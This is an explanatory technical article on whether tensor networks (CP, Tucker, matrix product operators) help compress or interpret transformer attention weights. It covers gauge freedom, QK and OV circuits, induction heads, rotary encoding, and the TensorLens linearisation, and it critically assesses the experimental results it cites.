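# Tensor networks and attention weights: do they help to compress or interpret transformers?

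## What are tensor networks, bonds and attention weights?

A tensor network represents one large array of numbers as several small arrays and a rule for multiplying them back into the large one. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe systems of many quantum particles, whose full description takes more numbers than any computer can store. Machine-learning researchers later applied them to neural networks, including the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer consists mostly of matrices of learned numbers, called weights. Some of these matrices are in its attention layers, which move information from one word of a text to another.

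Putting attention into tensor-network form can mean rewriting a layer in new notation without changing what it computes, replacing a trained model's weights with a smaller tensor network that approximates them, or training a model whose weights have tensor-network form from the start. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the other two, but all three use the same few ideas from algebra.

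### Tensors and contraction

In this field, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a colour image (height by width by colour channel) has three. Each index is called a mode, and the number of values it takes is the dimension of that mode. A tensor with $N$ modes of dimension $d$ holds $d^N$ numbers, so a tensor with many modes is usually too large to store in full.

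The word "rank" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Physicists such as Orús use it for the number of indices, as in *A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks* (2013). *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009), the standard mathematical survey, uses it for the number of simple terms that add up to the tensor. The second meaning extends the rank of a matrix and is the useful one for compression.

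Contraction is the one operation that a tensor network needs: take an index that two tensors share, multiply the matching entries, and sum over all values of the index. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

The sum runs over the shared index $k$, so the result has only the indices $i$ and $j$. A tensor network is a set of tensors plus a list of the indices to contract. An index that joins two tensors is called a bond, and the number of values it takes is the bond dimension. The product above is a network of two tensors with one bond of dimension $K$.

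Roger Penrose introduced a way of drawing tensor networks in 1971, and *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) explains it for people who study how neural networks work internally. Each tensor is a shape, and each index is a line coming out of it. A matrix product is then two shapes in a row, with one line between them and one loose line at each end. The loose lines are the indices of the result, so you can count them to see what kind of object the network produces. One of Taylor's examples is a sum over thirteen indices and ten tensors. The formula is tedious to parse, but the drawing is a ladder with no loose lines, so the result must be a single number.

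Contractions give the same result in any order, but the number of operations can differ a great deal. Orús gives an example of three tensors whose contraction takes $O(D^4)$ operations in one order and $O(D^5)$ in another, where $D$ is the bond dimension. The same happens with two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and a vector $v$. Computing $A(Bv)$ takes about $2n^2$ multiplications, while computing $(AB)v$ takes more than $n^3$. A network with few numbers is small, but its speed depends on how the software contracts it.

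### From the SVD to longer networks

The simplest useful network comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which exists for every matrix. It writes an $I \times J$ matrix $M$ as a sum of outer products:

$$M = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}.$$

An outer product $u v^{\top}$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. The $u_r$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_r$. The singular values $\sigma_r$ are positive and in decreasing order, and $R$ is the rank of the matrix. Multiplying the $\sigma_r$ into either the $u_r$ or the $v_r$ gives two thin matrices joined by one bond of dimension $R$. Together they have $R(I+J)$ entries. For a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix of rank 20, this is 40,000 numbers instead of a million.

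Trained matrices seldom have exactly low rank, so low-rank factorisation approximates them by dropping the terms with small singular values. Eckart and Young showed that keeping the $k$ largest terms gives the closest matrix of rank $k$. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Most factorised forms of higher-order tensors lack this guarantee of a best approximation.

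**CP.** The CP decomposition keeps the sum of outer products and puts one more vector into each term for every extra mode. For three modes,

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr},$$

which takes $R(I+J+K)$ numbers once the scale factors $\lambda_r$ are absorbed. A single index $r$ runs through all three factor matrices at once. The smallest $R$ that reproduces the tensor exactly is its CP rank.

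The CP decomposition resembles the SVD only in part. Computing the CP rank is NP-hard, and Kolda and Bader mention a $9 \times 9 \times 9$ tensor whose rank was then known only to be between 18 and 23. A best approximation of a given rank may not exist. Some tensors of rank three have rank-two tensors arbitrarily close to them, and as the fit improves, the two terms grow without limit and cancel each other. In practice people choose $R$ by trial and fit the factors by alternating least squares, which repeatedly cycles through the factor matrices, solving for each one while holding the others fixed. The result can depend heavily on the starting guess.

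**Tucker.** The Tucker decomposition gives each mode its own bond and joins the bonds in a small core tensor $G$:

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{s=1}^{S} G_{pqs}\, a_{ip}\, b_{jq}\, c_{ks}.$$

The Tucker form takes $PQS + IP + JQ + KS$ numbers. Each entry of the core is the weight on one combination of columns, one from each factor matrix. CP is the special case in which the core is diagonal. A common way to compute a Tucker form is to flatten the tensor into a matrix along each mode and keep the leading singular vectors of each matrix. This does not give the best fit, but it is a good starting point for further fitting. The weakness of the form is the size of its core, which has $R^N$ entries for $N$ modes with bonds of dimension $R$.

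**MPO.** The matrix product operator, which numerical analysts call a tensor-train matrix, starts from an ordinary matrix and first gives it more indices. Row 357 of a matrix with a thousand rows can carry the three digits 3, 5 and 7 in place of its number, and the columns can do the same. In general the row count factors as $I = I_1 I_2 \cdots I_N$ and the column count as $J = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_N$. The MPO is then a chain with one tensor for each pair of digits:

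$$W_{i_1 j_1 \ldots i_N j_N} = \sum_{\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_{N-1}} G^{(1)}_{i_1 j_1 \alpha_1}\, G^{(2)}_{\alpha_1 i_2 j_2 \alpha_2} \cdots G^{(N)}_{\alpha_{N-1} i_N j_N}.$$

The chain stores $\sum_n R_{n-1} I_n J_n R_n$ numbers, where $R_n$ is the dimension of the $n$-th bond and $R_0 = R_N = 1$. In *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) give the example of a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix represented by three tensors, with both bonds of dimension 20. The tensors store $2{,}000 + 40{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 44{,}000$ numbers, the same number as an ordinary rank-22 factorisation.

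Repeated SVDs produce the chain. In this example, the first SVD acts on a matrix with 100 rows, indexed by the first row digit and the first column digit, and 10,000 columns, indexed by the remaining digits. The left factor becomes the first tensor. The second SVD acts on the remainder, regrouped so that the new bond and the second pair of digits form the rows. All of the saving comes from truncation, which discards some of the singular values. If all of them are kept, both bonds can reach 100 and the chain has 1,020,000 entries, slightly more than the original matrix.

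| Form | Numbers stored | A million-entry array with every bond at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated SVD | $R(I+J)$ | 40,000 (for $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$) |
| CP, three modes | $R(I+J+K)$ | 6,000 (for $100 \times 100 \times 100$) |
| Tucker, three modes | $PQS + IP + JQ + KS$ | 14,000 (for $100 \times 100 \times 100$) |
| MPO | $\sum_n R_{n-1} I_n J_n R_n$ | 44,000 (for $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$) |

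These counts measure only storage. CP needs less storage than Tucker at equal bond dimension because it is more restrictive, and it may fit a given tensor much worse.

The person who reshapes the matrix also chooses the digits in the MPO. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), calls this imposed tensorisation. In mode-specific tensorisation, the indices already mean something, such as the layer or the position in a phrase. With imposed indices, splitting the same matrix differently can change the bond dimensions. Those dimensions also don't track the ordinary rank of the matrix, so it takes some work to determine what they measure in trained weights.

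### Gauge freedom and uniqueness

Any bond leaves room for a change that nobody can detect from outside. Take two tensors joined by a bond, here the matrices $A$ and $B$, and insert an invertible matrix $X$ next to its inverse:

$$AB = A\,(X X^{-1})\,B = (AX)(X^{-1}B).$$

The network now contains $AX$ and $X^{-1}B$, whose entries may be very different from the old ones, but it still computes the same product. Physicists call this gauge freedom. An MPO has it separately at every bond, and a Tucker form has it too, since a matrix multiplied into the core cancels against its inverse in a factor. Taylor adds that $X$ can be rectangular, which makes the bond wider without changing the result. The bond dimension of a network as written is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest bond dimension that can represent the tensor.

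A two-by-two case shows why this matters to anyone who hopes to read meaning from a bond:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

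In the first version, the bond's two values carry the first and second coordinates of the input. In the second, they carry the sum and difference of those coordinates. Both versions reproduce the matrix exactly, so we can't use the matrix to choose between them.

The usual remedy is to fix the gauge by convention. In the canonical form of a chain, each bond index labels the terms of an SVD that splits the chain at that bond, with perpendicular vectors on both sides and the singular values in order. This fixes the gauge, up to signs, when the singular values all differ. It does not in the example above, where both equal one. The method works for chains and trees but fails for networks with loops. It can also make weights harder to interpret. Kolda and Bader point out that the SVD is unique only because its vectors must be perpendicular. If a model's weights combine two directions that are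 not perpendicular, the canonical form will give a different pair.

CP is different. Its one index runs through three or more factors, and a matrix that mixes the columns of one factor generally has no inverse that the other factors could absorb together. Kruskal turned this into a theorem. Define the k-rank of a factor matrix as the largest $k$ such that every set of $k$ of its columns is linearly independent. A three-mode CP decomposition with $R$ terms is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within them, if

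$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2.$$

For $N$ modes, the k-ranks must sum to at least $2R + N - 1$. With two modes the sum would have to be at least $2R + 1$, which is impossible because each k-rank is at most $R$. This agrees with the sharp contrast that *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) draws with matrices, whose decompositions into rank-one terms are not unique once the rank is two or more.

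The condition is often easy to meet. Linearly independent columns in every mode are enough, a corollary that *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) uses throughout. Dependent columns can also meet the condition. For example, a $100 \times 100 \times 100$ tensor whose factors have k-rank 100 passes the test with up to 149 terms, more than the 100 dimensions of each mode. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, so a decomposition that fails the test may still be unique.

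Tarasov and colleagues conclude that CP is the natural choice when the factors themselves are supposed to be meaningful. That seems right, but uniqueness does not make a factor intelligible, and the uniqueness theorem covers only exact decompositions. A CP form of modest rank that approximates a trained weight tensor is a unique description of that approximation, but another run of the fitting algorithm may find a different approximation that is equally good.

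### An attention layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through linear maps and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each token separately.

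An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For example, the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 heads of size 64 in each layer, and its stream vectors have 768 numbers. Each head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape $64 \times 768$, and the output matrix $W_O$ has shape $768 \times 64$. Leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, a head does the following.

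1. For each token $i$ with stream vector $x_i$, it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each with 64 numbers.
2. For each token $i$ and each token $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}$. Later tokens are off limits, because the model has to predict them.
3. It turns the scores for token $i$ into positive numbers that add up to one, using the softmax function: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$.
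4. It forms the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ and adds $W_O r_i$, a vector of 768 numbers, to the stream at token $i$.

Programmers usually stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same result as running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so each head can be studied alone.

"Attention weights" is ambiguous. Many authors use it for the numbers $A_{ij}$, which change with every text. Elhage and colleagues call those numbers the attention pattern, which leaves "attention weights" free for the learned matrices, which stay fixed after training. People factorise the learned matrices, which contain 196,608 numbers per GPT-2 head and about 2.36 million per layer. Stacking the twelve query matrices of a layer gives a $64 \times 768 \times 12$ tensor whose last mode is the head, a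 structure that suits mode-specific tensorisation.

Later models vary the layout. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that Tarasov and colleagues use as their running example, has stream vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has 32 query heads of size 128 but only 8 key-value heads, each shared by four query heads. This sharing shrinks the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens while the model generates text. These dimensions give about 42 million attention weights per layer, or 1.34 billion over 32 layers, out of roughly 8 billion parameters in the whole model. A method that compresses only the attention weights can therefore remove at most about a sixth of this model's parameters.

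Most steps in an attention head are contractions, but the softmax is not, because it exponentiates and divides. This is the main obstacle to drawing a whole transformer as one tensor network. The weights alone are easier to handle. The query and key weights appear only as the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, called the QK matrix, and the value and output weights only as $W_O W_V$, the OV matrix. In GPT-2, each product sums over an index of size 64, so every head already contains two bonds of dimension 64.

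### Where the ideas came from

Frank Hitchcock wrote tensors as sums of rank-one terms in 1927, but the idea got little attention until psychologists needed it. Ledyard Tucker published his decomposition in the 1960s. In 1970, Carroll and Chang, and independently Harshman, developed CP. Harshman's data had three modes, for speakers, vowels and acoustic measurements, and he wanted to avoid the ambiguity of factor analysis on a two-way table. Researchers have therefore wanted meaningful factors from CP since they first put it to practical use.

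Chains of tensors came from physics. Describing a system of $N$ two-state particles takes $2^N$ numbers, and in 1992 Steve White introduced an algorithm for one-dimensional systems that in effect replaces them with a short chain of small tensors. *Matrix Product Density Operators*, by Verstraete, García-Ripoll and Cirac, extended such chains from pure quantum states to mixed states and general operators, which, like an MPO, have an input and an output index for each particle. Numerical analysts recast the chains as tensor trains and worked out stable algorithms for them.

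Much of the optimism about using tensor networks in neural networks comes from physics. A bond in a quantum chain limits how strongly the two sides can be entangled, and a modest bond is enough for the low-energy states of many one-dimensional systems with short-range interactions. The tensor network therefore both compresses the state and shows how its parts are correlated. Hamreras and colleagues, two of whom work at Multiverse Computing, hope for both benefits in neural networks. They argue that real data are highly structured, that trained weights should inherit this structure, and that small bonds may therefore be enough. They add that the bonds form internal spaces, absent from an ordinary weight matrix, where researchers could follow features through a layer.

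Whether tensor networks compress transformers well has to be tested empirically, because the arguments about local interactions in physics do not carry over to the rows and columns of a weight matrix. Interpretation is also made harder by gauge freedom, which changes what each value of a bond stands for. This freedom is harmless for compression, since every choice of $X$ gives the same matrix. But even when a network compresses a layer very well, it remains unclear which of its many equivalent forms, if any, a person should try to read.

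## How can attention be written exactly as a tensor network?

Apart from the softmax, an attention head is exactly a tensor network. Researchers avoid the softmax either by studying the weights alone, which gives results that hold for every input, or by holding the softmax's output fixed, which gives a linear description of the computation on a single input.

### One head as two networks

Let $X$ be the array of stream vectors, with one row per token. In GPT-2 small, a head's score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

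$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{a,b,c} X_{ia}\,(W_Q)_{ca}\,(W_K)_{cb}\,X_{jb}.$$

This is a chain of four tensors ($X$, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $X$ again) with a loose line at each end for the two tokens. The index $c$ is the bond between the query and key weights. Contracting only $c$ gives the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64. This matrix has 589,824 entries, while the two factors have 98,304 in total. Elhage and colleagues use the product for analysis and warn that running a model this way would be very inefficient.

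The other half of the head has the same form. Given the attention pattern $A$, the head adds

$$h(X)_{ia} = \sum_{j,b} A_{ij}\,(W_{OV})_{ab}\,X_{jb}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V,$$

to the stream, and the OV matrix has its own bond of dimension 64. The pattern $A$ acts only on token positions and $W_{OV}$ only on stream coordinates, so the two share no index. Elhage and colleagues write the pair as a tensor product, $A \otimes W_{OV}$. The pattern settles which tokens a head takes information from, and the OV matrix settles what it takes and where in the stream it puts it.

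Both bonds have gauge freedom, so a single coordinate of a query, key or value has no meaning by itself. The QK and OV matrices do not depend on the gauge, so they are safer to interpret than the stored query, key, value and output matrices.

Elhage and colleagues applied this form to a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. They multiplied the token embedding and unembedding matrices into the QK and OV matrices. The expanded matrices act directly on a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and have about 2.5 billion entries each. The expanded QK matrix links the current token to an earlier one, and the expanded OV matrix links that earlier token to the prediction. No tensor in the head links the current token to the prediction directly. So a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".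 Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

A whole layer is the sum over its heads plus the unchanged stream:

$$Y_{ia} = X_{ia} + \sum_{h} \sum_{j,b} A^{h}_{ij}\,(W^{h}_{OV})_{ab}\,X_{jb}.$$

One can also treat the head number $h$ as a bond of dimension 12 that joins a tensor holding all the patterns to a tensor holding all the OV matrices. Taylor notes that this resembles a matrix product operator, since the two tensors sit in a row and each has an input and an output index, the first for positions and the second for stream coordinates. The unchanged stream can be included as a thirteenth head whose pattern and OV matrix are both the identity, an option that Elhage and colleagues mention but do not adopt. Taylor thinks the plain sum over heads is probably more useful than the operator view, and people who study individual heads work with the sum.

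### What the softmax rules out

A network built from fixed tensors and several copies of the input always computes a polynomial in the input. The scores are a polynomial of degree two, but the attention pattern $A$ is not a polynomial. Its entries stay between 0 and 1 for every input, and a polynomial that is bounded everywhere must be constant, while the pattern changes with the input. So no fixed network reproduces a softmax layer on all inputs, however large its bonds, and an exact network requires a model designed without the softmax.

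Taylor's diagrams show a nonlinear step as a bubble drawn around part of the network. Everything inside the bubble must be contracted to a single tensor before the nonlinear function is applied, so the network can no longer be contracted in an arbitrary order.

Elhage and colleagues remove the bubble with a thought experiment in which they run the model once on a text, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held constant. In a model without MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, apart from layer normalisation, which rescales each stream vector by its own spread. The rest of layer normalisation folds into the neighbouring weights, and the scale factors can be frozen too.

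With the pattern frozen, the equation for $Y$ above is an ordinary tensor network applied to $X$. Taylor points out that the pattern is then the only tensor that acts on the position index, so it alone moves information between tokens. But a frozen pattern describes only one text. To see how the model computed the pattern, one has to go back to the scores.

### The induction head, step by step

In a two-layer model, the heads in the second layer can use the output of the heads in the first. The second layer copies the stream three times, to make queries, keys and values, and each copy is the sum of the original input and the first layer's output. Expanding all three sums gives eight terms. Taylor counts ten in total, including the direct path and the first layer's own output. Expanding the queries and keys is exact inside the scores but not after the softmax, because the softmax does not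 act on each term separately.

Taylor builds one of these terms by hand into an induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. For example, given "The quick brown fox […] the quick brown", the model should predict "fox".

1. A first-layer head attends from every token to the one before it. Its pattern is a fixed matrix $P$ with $P_{jl} = 1$ when $l = j-1$ and zeros elsewhere. The head therefore adds $W'_{OV}\,x_{j-1}$ to the stream at token $j$, where the prime marks first-layer weights. The stream at "fox" now also carries a transformed copy of "brown".
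2. A second-layer head makes its keys from this stream. If only the added part of the key matters, its score (without the scale factor) is
$$s_{ij} = \sum_{l} x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W'_O W'_V\, x_l\, P_{jl} = x_i^{\top} M x_{j-1}.$$
3. The product $M$ of the four weight matrices has to act roughly like an identity matrix, so that the score is high when $x_{j-1}$ resembles $x_i$. The current token is the second "brown". Its match is the first "brown", at position $j-1$, so the high score falls on position $j$, which holds "fox".
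4. The softmax turns the high score into a pattern concentrated on "fox".
5. The second head's OV matrix copies the "fox" vector into the stream at the last token, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a prediction.

The diagram of the score in step 2 is a straight line of matrices. It shows that $M$ has rank at most 64, because the line passes through two bonds of dimension 64. $M$ can therefore match tokens only on a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional stream.

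Taylor also ran a numerical check on six random vectors repeated three times, with $M$ set to the exact identity. The current token correctly attends to whatever followed it earlier in the sequence. However, the check is easy to pass because the vectors have 768 entries drawn between 0 and 1. A match scores about 256 and a mismatch about 192, so the softmax puts nearly all the attention on matches. The printed code also shifts the comparison in the wrong direction. It matches earlier tokens with the one after the current token, though this gives the same pattern when the sequence repeats exactly.

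The mathematics of the circuit was already in the 2021 framework. Elhage and colleagues write the second-layer scores as a tensor with six indices. Each term has the form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$, where $A_q$ moves information on the query side, $A_k$ moves information on the key side, and $W$ compares the two. The induction head is the term in which $A_q$ is the identity and $A_k$ attends to the previous token. Tarasov and colleagues call Taylor's contribution "purely notational". They are right that it adds no new theorems, but it does add a worked construction and a drawing that is much easier to check than a six-index formula.

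An error in the original work shows that easier checking has some value. To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product of their matrices. For speed, their software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which leaves a trace unchanged but can change a Frobenius norm. Drawn as a network, the squared norm is a closed loop in which each matrix appears twice, and the shortcut visibly changes the order of the loop. The corrected figure showed more composition. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the trained circuit is more complicated than the straight line.

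Elhage and colleagues also provide the evidence that trained models contain such circuits, and this evidence does not depend on the diagrams. The induction heads in their two-layer model worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. The heads' matching and copying matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that map a token's vector to something like itself.

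A diagram doesn't show which terms matter. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, so the expansion is useful only if a few of them account for most of the model's output. Elhage and colleagues tested part of this condition by deleting the terms in which one head's output passes through another head's values. These terms contributed little in their small model, but the researchers expected them to matter more in larger models.

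### Rotary encoding on the QK bond

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's stream, so position is already part of $X$ and the networks above need no change. Llama-3-8B and many other later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts inside the head. It splits the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the derivation. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then $R_i^{\top} R_j = R_{j-i}$, and the score becomes

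$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head. The rotation sits on the bond between the query and key weights. The head no longer has one QK matrix but a family of them, one for each distance between tokens.

The family has a simple structure. Pair number $r$ turns by $\theta_r = 10{,}000^{-2r/d_h}$ radians per token in the classic setting. For a single pair with query $(q_1, q_2)$ and key $(k_1, k_2)$ at distance $\Delta = j - i$, multiplying out the rotation gives

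$$(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2)\cos(\Delta\theta) + (q_2 k_1 - q_1 k_2)\sin(\Delta\theta).$$

*Momentum Attention* (2026) states the same decomposition with the opposite sign convention for the sine term. Summing over pairs gives every matrix in the family as a combination of the same $d_h$ fixed matrices, each of rank at most two, weighted by sines and cosines of the distance. The scores of a rotary head are therefore still an exact tensor network, with an extra tensor on the bond that has a third index for the distance.

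That extra tensor removes most of the gauge freedom. A matrix $M$ inserted on the bond now has to commute with every rotation. When the pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, $M$ can only rotate and rescale within each pair. For a head of size 128, this leaves 128 free parameters, compared with 16,384 for an ordinary QK bond. Because each pair has a known frequency, query and key coordinates in a rotary model have a meaning that they lack in GPT-2. The OV bond has no rotation, so it keeps all of its gauge freedom.

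Rotation also complicates the induction circuit, because $R_{j-i}$ now sits in the middle of $M$. In a head of size 64, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013. A head that recognises the same token at any distance must rely on the slow pairs, the slowest of which turns by only about 0.13 radians over a thousand tokens. Elhage and colleagues kept rotary encoding out of their models, partly to avoid what they call "distorted QK matrices".

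*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) points out that the formula requires zero biases and exact rotations, while real hardware stores rounded ones. Some models rotate only part of the bond. *AdaRoPE* (2026) notes that setting every frequency to zero turns the rotation into the identity matrix, which restores the ordinary QK matrix, and that setting only some to zero gives partial rotary encoding. In *LeRoPE* (2026), the frequencies are learned, so the tensor on the bond becomes part of the trained weights.

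### Stacking the weights of a whole model

The networks so far follow the computation. Another exact construction ignores the computation and collects the weights. Tarasov and colleagues stack the attention matrices of a model into one tensor with five modes:

$$\mathcal{W} \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times 4 \times H \times d \times d_h}.$$

The tensor's modes are the layer, the projection type (query, key, value or output), the head, the model dimension and the head dimension. The output matrix must be transposed and cut into one block per head to fit. For GPT-2 small, the shape is $12 \times 4 \times 12 \times 768 \times 64$, about 28.3 million numbers. A model whose heads share keys and values has fewer key and value heads than query heads, so it does not fit into one such tensor. For Llama-3-8B, Tarasov and colleagues use two tensors per layer, one for queries and outputs and one for keys and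 values.

This tensorisation is mode-specific, so a Tucker decomposition can give all heads the same factors and keep head-specific information in the core. Imposed tensorisation instead splits the row and column indices of a single $768 \times 64$ query matrix into digits, for example $768 = 8 \times 8 \times 12$ and $64 = 4 \times 4 \times 4$, to make a matrix product operator with three tensors. Both constructions are exact unless a bond is truncated.

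Even after the split is fixed, the digits depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation mixes the 768 coordinates that the digits label and can change every bond dimension in the chain, but it does not affect the layer index or the head index.

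Even so, not every named mode is meaningful. Each head of GPT-2 has its own gauge freedom on its own bonds, so coordinate 5 of one head is unrelated to coordinate 5 of another, or to coordinate 5 of the same head's values. A method that shares factors along the head dimension therefore compares coordinates that the model does not align. Rotary encoding aligns them for queries and keys, where the same coordinate has the same frequency in every head, but not for values and outputs. The model never sums over the layer and projection modes when it runs, so a bond on either mode reflects similarity between weight matrices, not a step of the computation.

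### TensorLens: one tensor for a whole model at one input

Freezing the attention patterns makes attention linear. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) also freezes everything else and obtains a single four-index tensor $\mathcal{T}$ for an entire transformer. The entry $\mathcal{T}_{ia,jb}$ gives the contribution of coordinate $b$ of input token $j$ to coordinate $a$ of output token $i$.

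The derivation for one block omits biases and replaces each operation with a tensor of this shape. Here $\delta$ is 1 when its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the model dimension.

- **Attention** with frozen patterns is the sum over heads from before: $\mathcal{A}_{ia,jb} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\,(W^h_{OV})_{ab}$.
- **Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of each stream vector, divides by its spread $\sigma_i$ and multiplies by learned gains $\gamma_a$. With $\sigma_i$ frozen, it is $\mathcal{L}_{ia,jb} = \delta_{ij}\,\gamma_a\,(\delta_{ab} - 1/D)/\sigma_i$.
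- **The feed-forward layer** applies a matrix $W_1$, a nonlinear function $\phi$ and a matrix $W_2$. Since $\phi(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{z}\, z$, one can record the ratio $g_{im} = \phi(z_{im})/z_{im}$ for each token and neuron and keep it fixed. This gives $\mathcal{M}_{ia,jb} = \delta_{ij} \sum_m (W_2)_{am}\, g_{im}\, (W_1)_{mb}$.
- **The residual connection** adds the identity $\mathcal{I}$.

For a block that normalises before each step, as GPT-2 does, the result is

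$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{block}} = (\mathcal{I} + \mathcal{M}\,\mathcal{L}_2)\,(\mathcal{I} + \mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{L}_1),$$

where each product sums over a token index and a coordinate index together. Multiplying the tensors of all blocks gives $\mathcal{T}$ for the model. Applied to the input that produced it, $\mathcal{T}$ returns the model's exact output.

That exactness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many other tensors also reproduce the output at one input. For example, if $F(X)$ is the model's output, the tensor $F(X)_{ia}\,X_{jb}/\lVert X \rVert^2$ reproduces it perfectly but contains no information about how the model works. Atad and colleagues say they chose some of their linearisations, such as the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, for simplicity. The case for their tensor therefore depends on experiments.

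In the main experiment, they reduced $\mathcal{T}$ to one relevance score per input token, masked up to 30% of the tokens starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved. A larger movement means the scores picked out tokens that mattered. They computed the scores either by taking the norm of each token-to-token slice of $\mathcal{T}$ or by projecting the slice onto the actual input and output vectors. The eight baselines combine attention matrices across layers by either multiplying them (attention rollout) or averaging them. The baselines use four versions of the matrix, from raw attention to versions that include value vectors, residual connections and normalisation.

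| Model and task | Best score from the tensor | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, image classification | above 0.82 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | above 0.158 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-Base, film reviews | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M, film reviews | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B, next-token prediction | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M, next-token prediction | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5, next-token prediction | 0.892 | 0.934 |

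The numbers are areas under the curve of hidden-state movement and can be compared only within a row. The tensor is clearly better on classification but not on next-token prediction, where averaging attention matrices over heads and layers does as well or better. Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative. The Gemma result fits that explanation, since Gemma is also a decoder and the tensor did well on it after Gemma was trained for sentiment. Still, language models are mainly for next-token prediction, and for that task the average is just as good by this measure and takes much less compute.

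A second experiment tested whether a tensor computed from some inputs also works on others. Hernandez and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a linear map can often approximate a relation such as "a teacher typically works at a school". Atad and colleagues averaged $\mathcal{T}$ over three examples of a relation in Pythia-1B, applied the average to new subjects, and counted how often the resulting top answer matched the model's. Over six random splits, the averaged tensor matched the model more often than Hernandez and colleagues' method did on most relations. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor, because the older method was designed for hidden states in the middle of the model and here started from the input embeddings. The test also included only examples of equal token length for which the correct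 answer was among the model's top 20 predictions.

The averaging was necessary because the patterns $A^h$, the spreads $\sigma_i$ and the ratios $g_{im}$ all come from running the model on $X$, so a different text gives a different tensor $\mathcal{T}$. Even close to $X$, $\mathcal{T}$ doesn't describe the model well, because it ignores how these frozen quantities would respond to a change in the input. It is therefore not the true derivative, whose error would shrink with the square of a small change. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it is only the size of the tensor's response to the change plus the size of the model's own response.

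Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reached nearly the same construction by blocking gradients through the nonlinear steps. The linear map reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden likewise reports that the match holds only at the chosen input, not at nearby inputs, and that each new sequence needs a new calculation.

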